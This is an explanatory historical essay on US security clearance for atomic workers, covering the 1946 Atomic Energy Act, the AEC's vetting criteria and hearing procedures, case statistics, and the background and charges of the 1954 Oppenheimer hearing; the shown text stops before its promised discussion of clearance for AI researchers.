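# Security clearance for atomic scientists, the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing, and clearance for AI researchers

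## Why atomic work came to require a clearance

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to a given kind of secret information. Anyone in the United States who wants to work with atomic secrets has needed one since 1946, when Congress put nearly all American nuclear work under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress also assigned the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate the people whom the agency and its contractors wanted to admit. The AEC no longer exists, but the Department of Energy still grants its clearance for atomic secrets, the Q clearance. The best-known person to lose a clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it developed the first atomic bombs. The AEC revoked his in 1954 after a four-week hearing. People still cite his case when they argue about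 how a government should decide whom to trust with dangerous knowledge, and the argument now extends to researchers who build artificial intelligence.

Clearance is the central tool of personnel security, the checks an organisation uses to decide whom to trust with its secrets. The process starts with a background investigation into a person's record, acquaintances and conduct. Anything in the resulting file that counts against the person is called derogatory information. An official then reads the file and decides whether the person should have clearance. The decision is a forecast of how someone will behave, so a person can lose a clearance without having broken any law.

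### Disloyalty and security risk

Officials may refuse a clearance because they consider a person disloyal or merely a security risk. Wulf (1976), who worked as a security officer for the AEC in California, explained the difference in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*. A person committed to destroying the American system of government is disloyal, and every disloyal person is a security risk. But someone who is not disloyal may also be a security risk, for example because they drink too much and might let a secret slip.

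In practice, people confused security risk with disloyalty. In 1953 President Eisenhower issued an order that applied a single security standard to all federal jobs, and his administration then announced that it had removed large numbers of "security risks" from the payroll. Many people assumed these were Communists. According to Wulf, a Senate committee examined the figures and concluded that only a small percentage of the removals involved disloyalty. A scientist who lost his clearance over his habits or his friends could find that the newspapers, and possibly his next employer, took him for a traitor.

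### Vetting during the war

Congress began checking the politics of government workers before the bomb project existed. The Hatch Act of 1939 barred members of organisations that advocated overthrowing the constitutional government from federal jobs, and in 1941 Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to look for such people among existing employees. Investigators reviewed several thousand complaints, which led to 36 dismissals. A committee of officials from several departments called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Wulf was less sure that the low number meant there was little to find. She pointed out that most Communist-front organisations did not count as subversive for the inquiry, and that the departments had little idea how to handle the cases they received.

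Scientists made the first attempt to keep atomic research secret. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, refugee physicists proposed in 1939 that their colleagues stop publishing on uranium fission. American scientists declined at first, but by the spring of 1940 a National Research Council committee had persuaded most of them to stop. That June the government's uranium research came under the National Defense Research Committee, whose rules required a clearance for every employee. The Army took over the programme in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan District, better known as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

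The Army put everyone through a routine clearance. If that turned up something worrying, or too little information, counterintelligence officers made a second, more thorough check. The second check was typically for scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from territory under Axis control. The project often badly needed these people, and trained scientists were always in short supply. Project leaders therefore adopted a policy of weighing the risk a person posed against what he could contribute to the weapon. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves recalled. He applied the policy to Oppenheimer in July 1943, ordering him cleared despite a counterintelligence report that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party.

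Clearance was only one layer of wartime security. Under compartmentalisation, even a cleared employee could learn only what his own task required, and the Army split the staff into small teams that could not discuss one another's work. Undercover agents took jobs in project offices and laboratories, and surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to follow suspects. When officers identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information to Soviet contacts, the laboratory discharged them, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where it could watch them.

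The project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion and over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the official Manhattan District history, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The National Counterintelligence Center counts about one hundred espionage cases and attributes most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance. These numbers don't measure how well the vetting worked, because they include only what the agents noticed.

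Some scientists thought that the security system was slowing the work down. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, told a committee of Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without compartmentalisation. He had opposed the policy throughout, and his estimate can't be checked. Edward Condon, who had come from the Westinghouse research laboratories, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy depressed him. Both men were objecting to limits on what cleared colleagues could tell each other, rather than to the vetting that decided who was cleared. Still, their complaints are early evidence that security could drive good people out of a laboratory as well as slow its work.

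### From the spy arrests to the statute

Groves's system rested on wartime Army authority, and after August 1945 Congress had to decide what would replace it. The Army backed the May-Johnson bill. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually President Truman rejected that bill because it gave the military too much power, as scientists from the project had strongly argued. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute on 20 December 1945, and its first version reflected the scientists' views. Groves opposed it, partly because of its weak security provisions and the small role it left for the military, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

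Events in Canada helped his side. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with 109 documents about Soviet military intelligence's spy network in Canada, according to Canadian Mysteries' *Cold War launched*. The public heard nothing of this for months. Then a Washington columnist reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets. Groves may have been the source, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*. In mid-February 1946 the Canadian government announced that it had arrested people whom the documents exposed.

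McMahon's bill was still before the Senate, and legislators now added amendments that the Nuclear Museum describes as instituting "strict security measures to ensure secrecy". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and Truman signed it on 1 August. The evidence that the Canadian arrests caused the clearance rule is mostly this sequence of events. Groves would have pressed for tighter security anyway, and he had allies in the Senate. But the bill began close to what the scientists wanted and ended up requiring an FBI investigation, and the arrests are the most plausible reason that the scientists' supporters in Congress accepted this requirement.

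During the war, one general could read an unfavorable file, decide he needed the man anyway, and order his clearance. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the investigation a legal requirement. It created a legal category for atomic secrets, Restricted Data, and denied access to anyone until the FBI had reported on his character, associations and loyalty and the AEC had judged that giving him access would not endanger the country. The act did not mention his usefulness as a factor in that judgment.

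### One owner, one employer

Unlike most people turned away by an employer on security grounds, nuclear specialists mostly could not find similar work elsewhere, because of other provisions in the same law. It made the AEC the sole owner of all plants for producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The AEC also owned the material itself, including any that private researchers lawfully produced. The President had to transfer the Army's atomic weapons, production plants, patents, drawings and technical information to the AEC. A company needed a licence to build or use equipment that ran on atomic energy, and the AEC could not issue one until it had reported on that use to the President, the President had sent the report to Congress, and Congress had then been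 in session for ninety days.

Secrecy also covered peaceful atomic work. Restricted Data included information about producing power from fissionable material, so an engineer who wanted to design reactors for electricity needed a clearance, just as a bomb designer did.

Scientists also could not avoid the rule by working outside the government. The AEC could hire companies and universities to run its plants and do its research, but each contractor first had to agree in writing to keep uncleared people away from Restricted Data. A chemist employed by a university therefore needed the same clearance as one employed by the government, and changing contractors made no difference. Going abroad was little help, since Congress also made it a crime to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing fissionable material outside the United States.

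The Act's clauses together restricted where an uncleared physicist could work, though none of them forbade him to earn a living. The restriction weighed most on specialists. Someone who had spent his career on isotope separation or weapon design had almost nowhere else to use his knowledge. A physicist who taught, or who studied questions outside Restricted Data, could carry on without a clearance. Congress also told the AEC to supply material for independent research and to leave the results of research it paid for open to publication unless the law prohibited it. Only evidence about physicists' careers, rather than the text of the statute, could show how far this freedom protected them in practice.

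### The institutions

Five commissioners headed the AEC. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and none of them could hold another job. Under them, a general manager, also a presidential appointee, ran the agency day to day. By the time of the Oppenheimer hearing, the general manager was Kenneth Nichols. He had helped manage security during the war as an Army colonel and district engineer of the Manhattan District, and he now managed it at the AEC.

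The commissioners got scientific advice from the General Advisory Committee. The President appointed its nine civilian members, who met at least four times a year, and Oppenheimer was its first chairman. The committee had no power to make decisions, but its members saw the most sensitive programmes in the country, and their advice on which weapons to build carried weight.

Congress oversaw the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could summon witnesses and demand papers. The commissioners therefore had to consider how politicians would react to almost everything they did, and some scientists thought they worried about this too much. In a 1948 letter described in Hewlett and Duncan's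 *Atomic Shield*, Louis Ridenour, dean of the graduate school at the University of Illinois, complained that the AEC's leaders avoided acts that "might be unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress". Ridenour was a sharp-tongued campaigner, and his letter is better evidence of how scientists saw the AEC than of why the commissioners acted as they did.

The FBI gathered and reported the facts about each applicant, and also investigated violations of the Act. The AEC decided whether to grant clearance, and its officials had to do so largely from a file that other people had compiled.

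Soviet espionage at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945 was the most successful of the war, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and the project's agents learned of it only after the war ended. The Manhattan District's own historians wrongly believed that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The page containing that claim was missing from the published history until the Federation of American Scientists noticed and the Department of Energy released it. The system that Congress created in 1946 investigated people more formally than Groves had and held far more power over their working lives.

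## What the law and the Commission's rules required, and how many people they covered

Under the clearance rule in section 10 of the 1946 Act, the FBI had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC had to decide whether his access would "not endanger the common defense or security". Congress defined none of these terms. AEC officials had to work out what they meant, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) printed the resulting regulations and criteria in its ninth semiannual report.

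Character came to mean a person's habits and reliability, such as whether he drank too much, had a criminal record, told the truth on forms or could keep a secret. Associations were the people and organisations he was connected with, including relatives. Loyalty was his allegiance to the United States. The Act therefore covered, from the beginning, security risks as well as disloyalty.

The AEC also had to reach a positive finding that giving a person access would be safe. If officials could not decide, the person did not get access.

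Congress allowed two exceptions. In an emergency, the AEC could hire its own staff before the FBI had reported on them. People who had worked for the Manhattan District could keep their access while they waited for the FBI to investigate them, so the AEC could keep its laboratories staffed when it took them over in January 1947.

### How a case proceeded

In late 1950, a contractor that wanted to hire an engineer interviewed him first and, if he was acceptable, gave him a personal history questionnaire, a fingerprint card and an extract of the Atomic Energy Act. Staff at Holmes & Narver, which built the nuclear test facilities at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, found the questionnaire troublesome because it asked for so much detail about an applicant's past. The FBI then investigated the engineer and reported to the AEC. Security staff at the AEC's local office read the report, and if they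 found nothing serious, the office's manager granted the clearance. The great majority of cases ended at this stage.

If the report contained something serious, the local office put the case on hold and the manager referred it to the director of security in Washington. For someone already at work, the manager also consulted the employer and decided whether he could keep working in the meantime. If the doubt remained, the manager or his representative handed the engineer a letter setting out the allegations in as much detail as security allowed. The engineer had ten days to answer in writing and say that he would attend a hearing. If he did not answer, he lost the chance of a hearing, and the manager made a recommendation based on the existing file.

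A Personnel Security Board held the hearing. The manager chose its three members from AEC employees, contractors' employees and other people he considered qualified. Each member needed a Q clearance, and where practical, one had to know the engineer's field. The engineer had seventy-two hours to object to a member, and the manager ruled on the objection. The hearing was closed to the public, and the engineer could have a lawyer, call witnesses and testify.

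The regulations required board members to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and to make clear that they were conducting "an inquiry and not a trial". In a complex case the manager could appoint someone to help the board bring out the facts, but that person was not to give it an opinion on the merits. Because the proceedings were informal, the board gave the engineer wide latitude in what he could present, but it could also admit hearsay (second-hand reports of what somebody had said or done) and take a refusal to testify into account.

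The board decided by majority vote and had to say whether each allegation was true, what significance it had, and why. The manager then reviewed the record and made his own recommendation. If he recommended denial, the engineer had five days to ask for a review by the AEC's Personnel Security Review Board and twenty days to file a written argument. The AEC had begun setting up the review board at the end of 1947. Its first chairman was Owen Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice, and the other four members were a diplomat, two company presidents and the physicist Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

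The general manager made the final decision. Winning before the local board did not guarantee clearance, because the general manager could send favourable recommendations, as well as unfavourable ones, to the review board.

A few months earlier, the engineer would have had no right to a hearing, because the AEC originally gave hearings only to people already in the programme. It extended them to applicants in September 1950. The number of cases heading for a hearing then rose markedly at its Santa Fe office, which oversaw Los Alamos.

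### What counted against a person

The AEC published criteria for judging these files on 5 January 1949, two years after it began work, and adopted a revised version on 17 November 1950. Officials at Santa Fe thought the 1950 criteria allowed more uniform evaluation across the AEC's offices, which suggests that different offices had sometimes decided similar files differently.

The revised criteria divided derogatory information into two categories, and an official needed only grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an item was true. Category A information created a presumption that the person was a security risk. The first four entries applied to the person's spouse as well:

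- espionage, sabotage, treason or sedition, including attempts and help given to others
- association with spies, suspected spies or representatives of hostile foreign nations
- membership of an organisation that the Attorney General had declared subversive, unless the member left at that point or otherwise showed that he rejected its aims
- advocating violent revolution, in public or in private

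The third entry also covered what a person had done before the Attorney General's declaration, if he should have known the organisation's aims. The remaining Category A entries concerned the applicant alone and covered lying on the security questionnaire, serious breaches of security rules, serious mental illness without evidence of cure, felonies that suggested habitual crime, and addiction to alcohol or drugs.

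For Category B information, officials had to weigh a person's attitudes and the extent of his activities before deciding whether to presume a risk. The category included sympathetic interest in communism or fascism, sympathetic association with Communist Party members, identification with a front organisation, and refusal of wartime military service for reasons that were not clearly religious. A single entry covered dishonesty, homosexuality and carelessness with secrets.

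Much of Category B concerned the politics of people the applicant knew. A "close continuing association" with someone who had subversive interests could count against him. Living with that person, visiting frequently or writing often could qualify as such an association. Moving away did not necessarily end it if circumstances made renewed contact probable.

The important entry for scientists from abroad covered close relatives living in a hostile country or its satellites. The AEC feared that a foreign government could pressure the relatives to make the scientist reveal secrets or commit sabotage. On paper, though, the entry applied only if the scientist's own views or activities were sympathetic to subversive causes, so it did not cover an anti-communist émigré with a mother in Prague.

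In a later programme that gave companies permits to see secret atomic information, the AEC set separate conditions for considering non-citizens. Among other things, the applicant had to have unique skills that the job needed, and a search for a comparable citizen had to have failed. Officials also had to ask whether they could learn enough about the applicant's past to reach a decision. Meeting all the conditions did not guarantee that the case would be processed.

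A manager could also judge facts outside these lists to be derogatory. He had to consider the favourable information too, and reach what the Atomic Energy Commission called an "over-all, common-sense judgment".

This judgment again took into account how much the project needed the person, which Groves had considered during the war but Congress had left out of the Act. The criteria required officials to balance "the cost to the program of not having his services" against the risk. After a hearing, the manager had to collect information on how a denial would affect the atomic energy programme. This presumably helped an eminent physicist more than a pipefitter. But the regulations kept the information the manager collected from the person and his lawyer, so he could not correct an official who underrated his work.

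### Who had to remove the doubt

Under the criteria, substantially derogatory information in a person's file was enough to establish doubt about his eligibility. If the board could not then find that clearing him would be safe, it had to recommend denial, which in effect put the burden of proof on the employee.

The employee also had to answer a case he could see only in part. The board read the FBI's reports, but he and his lawyer could not. They knew only what was in the manager's letter and what came out at the hearing. The board could ask the manager to produce a witness for the employee to question, but the regulations warned that "confrontation may not be possible" because sources were confidential. For example, a man accused of attending a Communist meeting in 1938 might have to rebut the charge without learning who had made it.

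This secrecy had a practical purpose, since people who expected their names to come out might have refused to talk to the FBI. The Bureau would then have had less to report about everyone, including real spies. But secrecy also made errors harder to catch, because the person under investigation, who was best placed to notice them, never saw the report.

Captain Waters, of the AEC's security staff, once explained that when someone caught a mistake in a file, the FBI would verify the facts and add a correction but would not remove the false information. When the AEC cleared someone, its decision did not generally reach the FBI's file. If that person later applied to the Defense Department, its officials could find the old allegations in the file without automatically being told that the AEC had considered them and cleared him.

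### The presidential loyalty orders

The AEC's own employees were also subject to the President's rules for the whole civil service. In November 1946 Truman appointed a temporary commission to examine how departments kept disloyal people out. According to Wulf, it found that departments judged loyalty by widely different standards. The Civil Service Commission, the government's central personnel agency, had been unable to investigate a large share of applicants, so departments had relied almost entirely on the oath and affidavit that each new employee signed.

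Truman's Executive Order 9835, issued in March 1947, allowed a department to reject an applicant or dismiss an employee on loyalty grounds only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal. In 1951 he lowered the threshold to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. The test was still loyalty, but an employee could now lose his job because officials were unsure whether he was loyal.

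In August 1950 Congress also gave the heads of eleven agencies, including the AEC, power to suspend employees immediately and dismiss them in the interest of national security, with no outside review. Eisenhower extended this power to the rest of the government in April 1953 through Executive Order 10450, which replaced Truman's loyalty programme. Each person's employment now had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". In the preamble (Federal Register, *Executive Order 10450*, 1953), Eisenhower described government employment as a privilege and required employees to be reliable, trustworthy and of good character as well as loyal.

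For example, under Truman's order, a department could not dismiss a loyal clerk on loyalty grounds for drinking heavily, although it might have disciplined him for his conduct. Under Eisenhower's order, it could treat the drinking as a threat to national security, and any official who wanted to keep him had to be satisfied that there was no such threat.

Atomic workers had faced this kind of test since 1947, because under the Act their access had always depended on whether it would endanger security. In Wulf's account, the AEC largely set its own security policy and in some respects was an example for other agencies. The 1953 order brought the rest of the government closer to the AEC's approach, so it probably changed less for an AEC physicist than for a clerk in the Agriculture Department.

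### How many people went through the system

The FBI investigated about 200,000 people for the atomic programme between January 1947 and the end of 1950, or roughly 50,000 a year. The total includes the entire staff that the AEC took over from the Manhattan District, so not everyone counted was new to the programme.

The AEC carried out a further review in about 2,300 of these cases, just over 1 per cent. It cleared some 700 of those people after additional investigation, an interview or a hearing. The other 1,600 resigned, left before a final decision or were denied clearance. The AEC reported these outcomes as one figure, so the number of denials is unknown, but at most about 0.8 per cent of the people investigated were denied clearance.

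The FBI had more cases than it could handle. The National Archives' *Classification 116*, a guide to the Bureau's files on atomic applicants, calls the number "enormous". The Bureau investigated AEC staff and contractors' employees, and in 1947 it had also agreed to investigate the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and, when the AEC asked, whole companies and their top officers. In 1951 the Bureau began lobbying for a change in the law.

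The Bureau also discussed with the Justice Department whether the existing Act could be read to let the depth of an investigation depend on the sensitivity of the information a person would see. This was an early proposal for graduated vetting, in which people who could do more harm undergo more thorough checks.

In April 1952 Congress passed a law that transferred background investigations of most contractors' employees from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI continued to investigate the AEC's own staff, contractors' employees in vitally important or sensitive positions, and any case that pointed to possible disloyalty. The AEC therefore had to review its contractors' operations and sort jobs by how much secret information each involved. The National Archives dates the transfer to October 1952, but the Santa Fe office was working under the new system from 1 July.

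In the year to June 1953, the Santa Fe office sent 7,268 requests to the Civil Service Commission and 3,692 to the FBI. The total of nearly 11,000 was close to the yearly average for the previous two years, when it had sent the FBI about 21,000. The amendment moved roughly two-thirds of the office's cases from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission but didn't reduce the number of people who needed investigating.

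According to its records, the Santa Fe office put an estimated 700 cases on hold over about three years, and 56 of them went to a formal hearing. By mid-1953, 28 of the 56 had ended in clearance and 18 in denial. Another 8 were awaiting a final decision, and 2 had ended without a decision because of a cancellation.

About three in five people who received a decision after a hearing won. This figure doesn't measure the chances of everyone with a bad report, because people with stronger cases were probably more willing to go through a hearing, and others may have found another job rather than wait.

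### Did clearance slow the work?

AEC field managers discussed clearance in about 1951 and concluded that its difficulties were not great enough to hold back the programme's objectives. They ran the plants and laboratories and would have known if a major project had stalled for lack of cleared staff.

Still, officials at AEC headquarters hoped that lighter checks for less sensitive jobs would let the FBI investigate key people faster. They also wanted to rely less on emergency clearances, which they considered a security weakness. Managers needed these mainly because ordinary clearances did not always arrive in time.

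Many of the builders at Eniwetok started with a "P" approval, a lighter check for people whose work did not involve Restricted Data. By 1950 this meant searching the FBI's central files for a man's name and fingerprints, which usually took at least thirty days. As the tests approached, about 430 of these men needed full Q clearances, and each had to fill in a new questionnaire. Holmes & Narver's staff had to find these men across the atoll, and did not submit the last requests until the middle of November. The surge in requests overloaded the investigators, and waiting times rose considerably.

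The AEC found ways to reduce the delays. Its representative in Honolulu could grant P approval, after a local check, to workers recruited in Hawaii who had lived there for at least ten years, which greatly sped up hiring. At its building sites, the AEC tried to finish the unclassified construction before starting classified work, so that fewer workers needed clearance.

Such measures may explain how the managers could be right about the programme even though many people waited a long time for clearance. The managers were judging only whether the programme was meeting its objectives, and the work stayed on schedule partly because people planned it around clearance. That planning took time and effort, and some of the shortcuts meant weaker checks.

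### People missing from the counts

These figures cover only people for whom clearance was requested, so they leave out anyone who decided not to seek atomic work. A young physicist who had joined a left-wing club as a student might have read the criteria and taken a university job instead. He would not appear among the 200,000 people investigated or the 1,600 who left or were denied clearance.

Employers dropped some clearance requests before the AEC had decided them. Until September 1950, some local security offices spoke confidentially with employers about cases on hold to find out whether they still wanted to proceed. The problem in these cases was usually the applicant's character or habits rather than his loyalty. If the employer dropped the request, the AEC had no denial to record, and the applicant might never have learned why he didn't get the job.

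The AEC banned these conversations unless Washington authorised them. Officials at Santa Fe mostly approved, because the practice could have embarrassed the agency, but noted that more cases now had to go through the slow, expensive process for files on hold. Part of the rise in contested cases after 1950 therefore came from the new rules rather than from riskier applicants or more suspicious officials.

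Resignations are similarly hard to interpret. An employee who received a letter of allegations might resign because the charges were true, because he could not afford a lawyer, or because he did not want to discuss his friends in front of three strangers. When the Civil Service Commission reported on Eisenhower's order in *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, it also grouped resignations with terminations and sorted them by type of derogatory information. These counts show what officials held against the employees who resigned, but not whether they could have proved it.

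## The Oppenheimer hearing: charges, procedure and testimony

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case came before a Personnel Security Board in April 1954. He was then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and an occasional consultant to the AEC, under a contract due to expire at the end of June. Most of what the board heard about his politics had been in government files for more than ten years. Officials had that information when they cleared him in 1943 and again in 1947.

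### What the files contained

The FBI opened a file on Oppenheimer in March 1941. The previous December he had attended a meeting at the home of Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley. Two California Communist Party officials whom agents were already watching also attended. The FBI soon added Oppenheimer to its list of people to arrest in a national emergency.

Investigators found many Communists among the people close to Oppenheimer. His wife Kitty, his brother Frank, his sister-in-law Jackie and his former fiancée, Jean Tatlock, had all belonged to the Communist Party. Several of his colleagues and best students also had Communist ties. He had given money through the party to the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War, but he denied ever having joined the party. Linder (2020) writes in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* that he admitted the friendships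 and donations on his security questionnaire when the Army was considering him for Los Alamos.

Groves knew all this when he ordered the clearance in July 1943. He told his officers to issue it "irrespective of the information which you have" because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". The officers went on watching Oppenheimer. They tapped his telephone and read his mail, and his bodyguard was really a counterintelligence agent.

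### The Chevalier incident

The most serious item in the file concerned a conversation in Oppenheimer's kitchen in early 1943, shortly before he moved to Los Alamos. An official at the Soviet consulate in San Francisco had asked George Eltenton, a British scientist who worked for Shell Oil, to find out about the research at Berkeley. Eltenton turned to Chevalier. When Chevalier and his wife came to dinner, he followed Oppenheimer into the kitchen and told him that Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, and by his own account called the idea treasonous. Chevalier later claimed that he had only been reporting the request, but according to Linder, Chevalier's wife recalled years afterwards that he had wanted the Soviets to have the information.

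Oppenheimer told no security officer about the conversation for some eight months. After that he gave several accounts of it.

| Date | Listener | Oppenheimer's account |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 1943 | Boris Pash, Army counterintelligence | Eltenton was seeking information, and an intermediary had approached three men. He would not name the intermediary. |
| 12 September 1943 | John Lansdale, Manhattan Project security | He still refused to name the intermediary. |
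| December 1943 | Groves | The intermediary was Chevalier. By some accounts, he added that Chevalier had approached only one man, his brother Frank. |
| 5 September 1946 | FBI agents | Chevalier had approached only Oppenheimer himself. He had invented the other contacts. |
| April 1954 | The Personnel Security Board | He repeated the 1946 account and admitted lying to Pash. |

He said he invented the story to protect Chevalier, whom he considered innocent and whom officers might easily have identified if he had described a single approach. The explanation is odd, because a story about three approaches made the unnamed intermediary look much more like a spy. Either the 1943 story was true and Oppenheimer had been hiding part of a wider espionage attempt ever since, or it was false and he had sent counterintelligence officers looking for people who did not exist during the war.

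The officials who brought the case were unsure which version to believe. In February 1954 Groves telephoned Nichols, the AEC's general manager, to say that the defence wanted him as a witness. Nichols replied that the two of them might now learn the truth about Chevalier, and asked, "Is he protecting Frank?" Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* quotes the exchange from Nichols's diary.

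The AEC had already considered the incident. When the FBI reinvestigated the holders of wartime clearances, agents interviewed about two dozen of Oppenheimer's associates. By then their files included his admission that he had lied to Pash. Groves and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his support, and Lansdale, who had questioned him in 1943, also vouched for him. In August 1947 the five commissioners, including Lewis Strauss, voted unanimously to clear him.

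### From policy dispute to security case

Strauss, a wealthy former banker, was also a trustee of the Institute for Advanced Study and had recruited Oppenheimer to run it. They soon fell out over AEC policy. In 1949 Strauss objected to sending radioactive isotopes to researchers abroad, because a hostile country might find a military use for them. Oppenheimer told a congressional hearing that isotopes were far less important than electronic devices but "far more important than, let us say, vitamins". The other commissioners had already opposed Strauss on the shipments, and he felt Oppenheimer had humiliated him in public.

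Their disagreement over the hydrogen bomb had larger consequences. Such a bomb gets its power from fusing light atoms. An Air Force general told the commissioners that it might be thousands of times as powerful as existing weapons, though nobody yet had a working design. In the autumn of 1949, a few weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme. The committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised against it on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. Strauss and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied against this advice. In January 1950 Truman directed the AEC to continue work on the weapon.

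Oppenheimer's later advice made him enemies in the Air Force, which had staked its prestige and budget on long-range bombers. In 1951 he contributed to a study that recommended small tactical weapons for the defence of Western Europe, rather than reliance on large hydrogen bombs alone. The next summer he played a minor part in another study, which urged more spending on radar and other defences against attack. This advice had no bearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep a secret, but someone who already suspected him could see a pattern in it.

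Eisenhower made Strauss his adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and appointed him chairman of the AEC that June. According to the web history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which shares its title with the published transcript, Strauss told the President he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. But Strauss wanted to avoid a public fight. When Senator Joseph McCarthy considered investigating Oppenheimer, Strauss wrote to another senator that the plan was ill-advised and that "some of the so-called evidence will not stand up". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also considered an inquiry but decided against it. Its members feared making Oppenheimer a martyr and recognised that the FBI had probably obtained much of the evidence illegally.

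A letter from William Borden ended this hesitation. Borden, a lawyer and former executive director of the Joint Committee, had been preoccupied with Oppenheimer's file since he first read it in November 1950. He had drawn up nearly four hundred questions about Oppenheimer and commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb programme that blamed Oppenheimer for much of the delay. On 7 November 1953 Borden wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that "more probably than not J. Robert Oppenheimer is an agent of the Soviet Union".

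Historians differ on whether Strauss prompted Borden's letter. Linder writes that Strauss set Borden to work on what was essentially a prosecution brief. Borden, who had reason to present himself as independent, insisted he had acted on his own initiative. The chronology in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* fits his claim a little better, since by that account Strauss heard of the allegations only on 30 November.

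The FBI's reviewers concluded that Borden had distorted many of the facts in his letter to make them more forceful, though they still considered Oppenheimer "a serious security threat". An AEC security official called the letter's allegations "a rehash of old stuff".

Eisenhower learned of the accusation on 2 December and the next day ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Linder quotes the directive as ordering a "complete bar". Eisenhower was not sure that the accusation was true, but he wrote in his diary that, if it was, acting now would be like "trying to find a door for a burned-down stable".

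Politics explains some of the urgency. On 6 November the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, had accused Truman of knowingly protecting a Communist spy in the Treasury, and Eisenhower's staff worried that McCarthy would soon attack their own administration in the same way. It would have been very damaging if he had discovered that they had received Borden's letter and done nothing. Regardless of McCarthy, a responsible government also had to investigate when a former senior congressional official accused a man with access to the most sensitive atomic secrets of working for the Soviet Union.

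Strauss and Nichols hoped that Oppenheimer would resign quietly. On 21 December they showed him a draft of the charges, discussed resignation and gave him less than a day to decide. They would not let him keep the draft. He went to consult two former AEC lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The next day he wrote to Strauss that he could not resign, because doing so would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government.

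The two sides kept looking for a compromise until March. Strauss offered to try to have the charges withdrawn if Oppenheimer resigned. Oppenheimer's side suggested that the AEC restore his clearance and let it run out in June without consulting him. Strauss and Nichols rejected this, although it would have kept him away from secrets as effectively as a resignation. Restoring the clearance would have vindicated Oppenheimer, and a resignation would have looked like an admission, so the dispute was by then about his reputation as much as his access.

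### The charges

Nichols sent the formal letter, drafted by AEC lawyer Harold Green, on 23 December. Nichols wrote that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's "veracity, conduct and even your loyalty", and that the AEC had to suspend his clearance until the matter was resolved. He cited the tests in both the Atomic Energy Act and Eisenhower's 1953 order. The commissioners who cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 had applied only the Act.

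The letter is usually said to contain 24 charges, 23 about his associations and one about the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* divides the letter differently and counts 24, not including the one about the hydrogen bomb. Most of the charges concerned events from 1938 to 1943. They dealt with his family, his donations, his relationship with Tatlock, the former students he had brought into the bomb project, and Chevalier. The AEC's published criteria covered this kind of information.

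The hydrogen bomb charge differed in kind from the others, and part of it concerned Oppenheimer's opinions. Nichols accused him of opposing the weapon on moral and political grounds, of claiming that it was not feasible, and of arguing that the country lacked the facilities and scientists to develop it. The AEC had asked Oppenheimer's committee for its opinion, so Nichols was in effect charging him with answering. The rest of the charge concerned behaviour that, if the allegations were true, was closer to obstruction than to advice. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the weapon after Truman's decision, had not cooperated fully, had persuaded other scientists not to work on the project, and had circulated the committee's reports at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against it.

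The charge had weak points. Nichols quoted the advisory committee's 1949 estimate of a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Oppenheimer, its chairman, had dismissed the bomb as unfeasible. Nichols also asserted that the opposition Oppenheimer led had "definitely slowed down" development. On 6 April 1954 McCarthy claimed on television that Communists in government had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, and the next day Eisenhower denied at a news conference that there had been any delay. The public did not yet know that his own AEC was accusing Oppenheimer of causing one.

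### How the AEC prepared its case

The AEC's regulations called for an inquiry rather than a trial, but they gave the agency a good deal of discretion. Strauss used that discretion to make the hearing more like a trial in which only one side could prepare properly.

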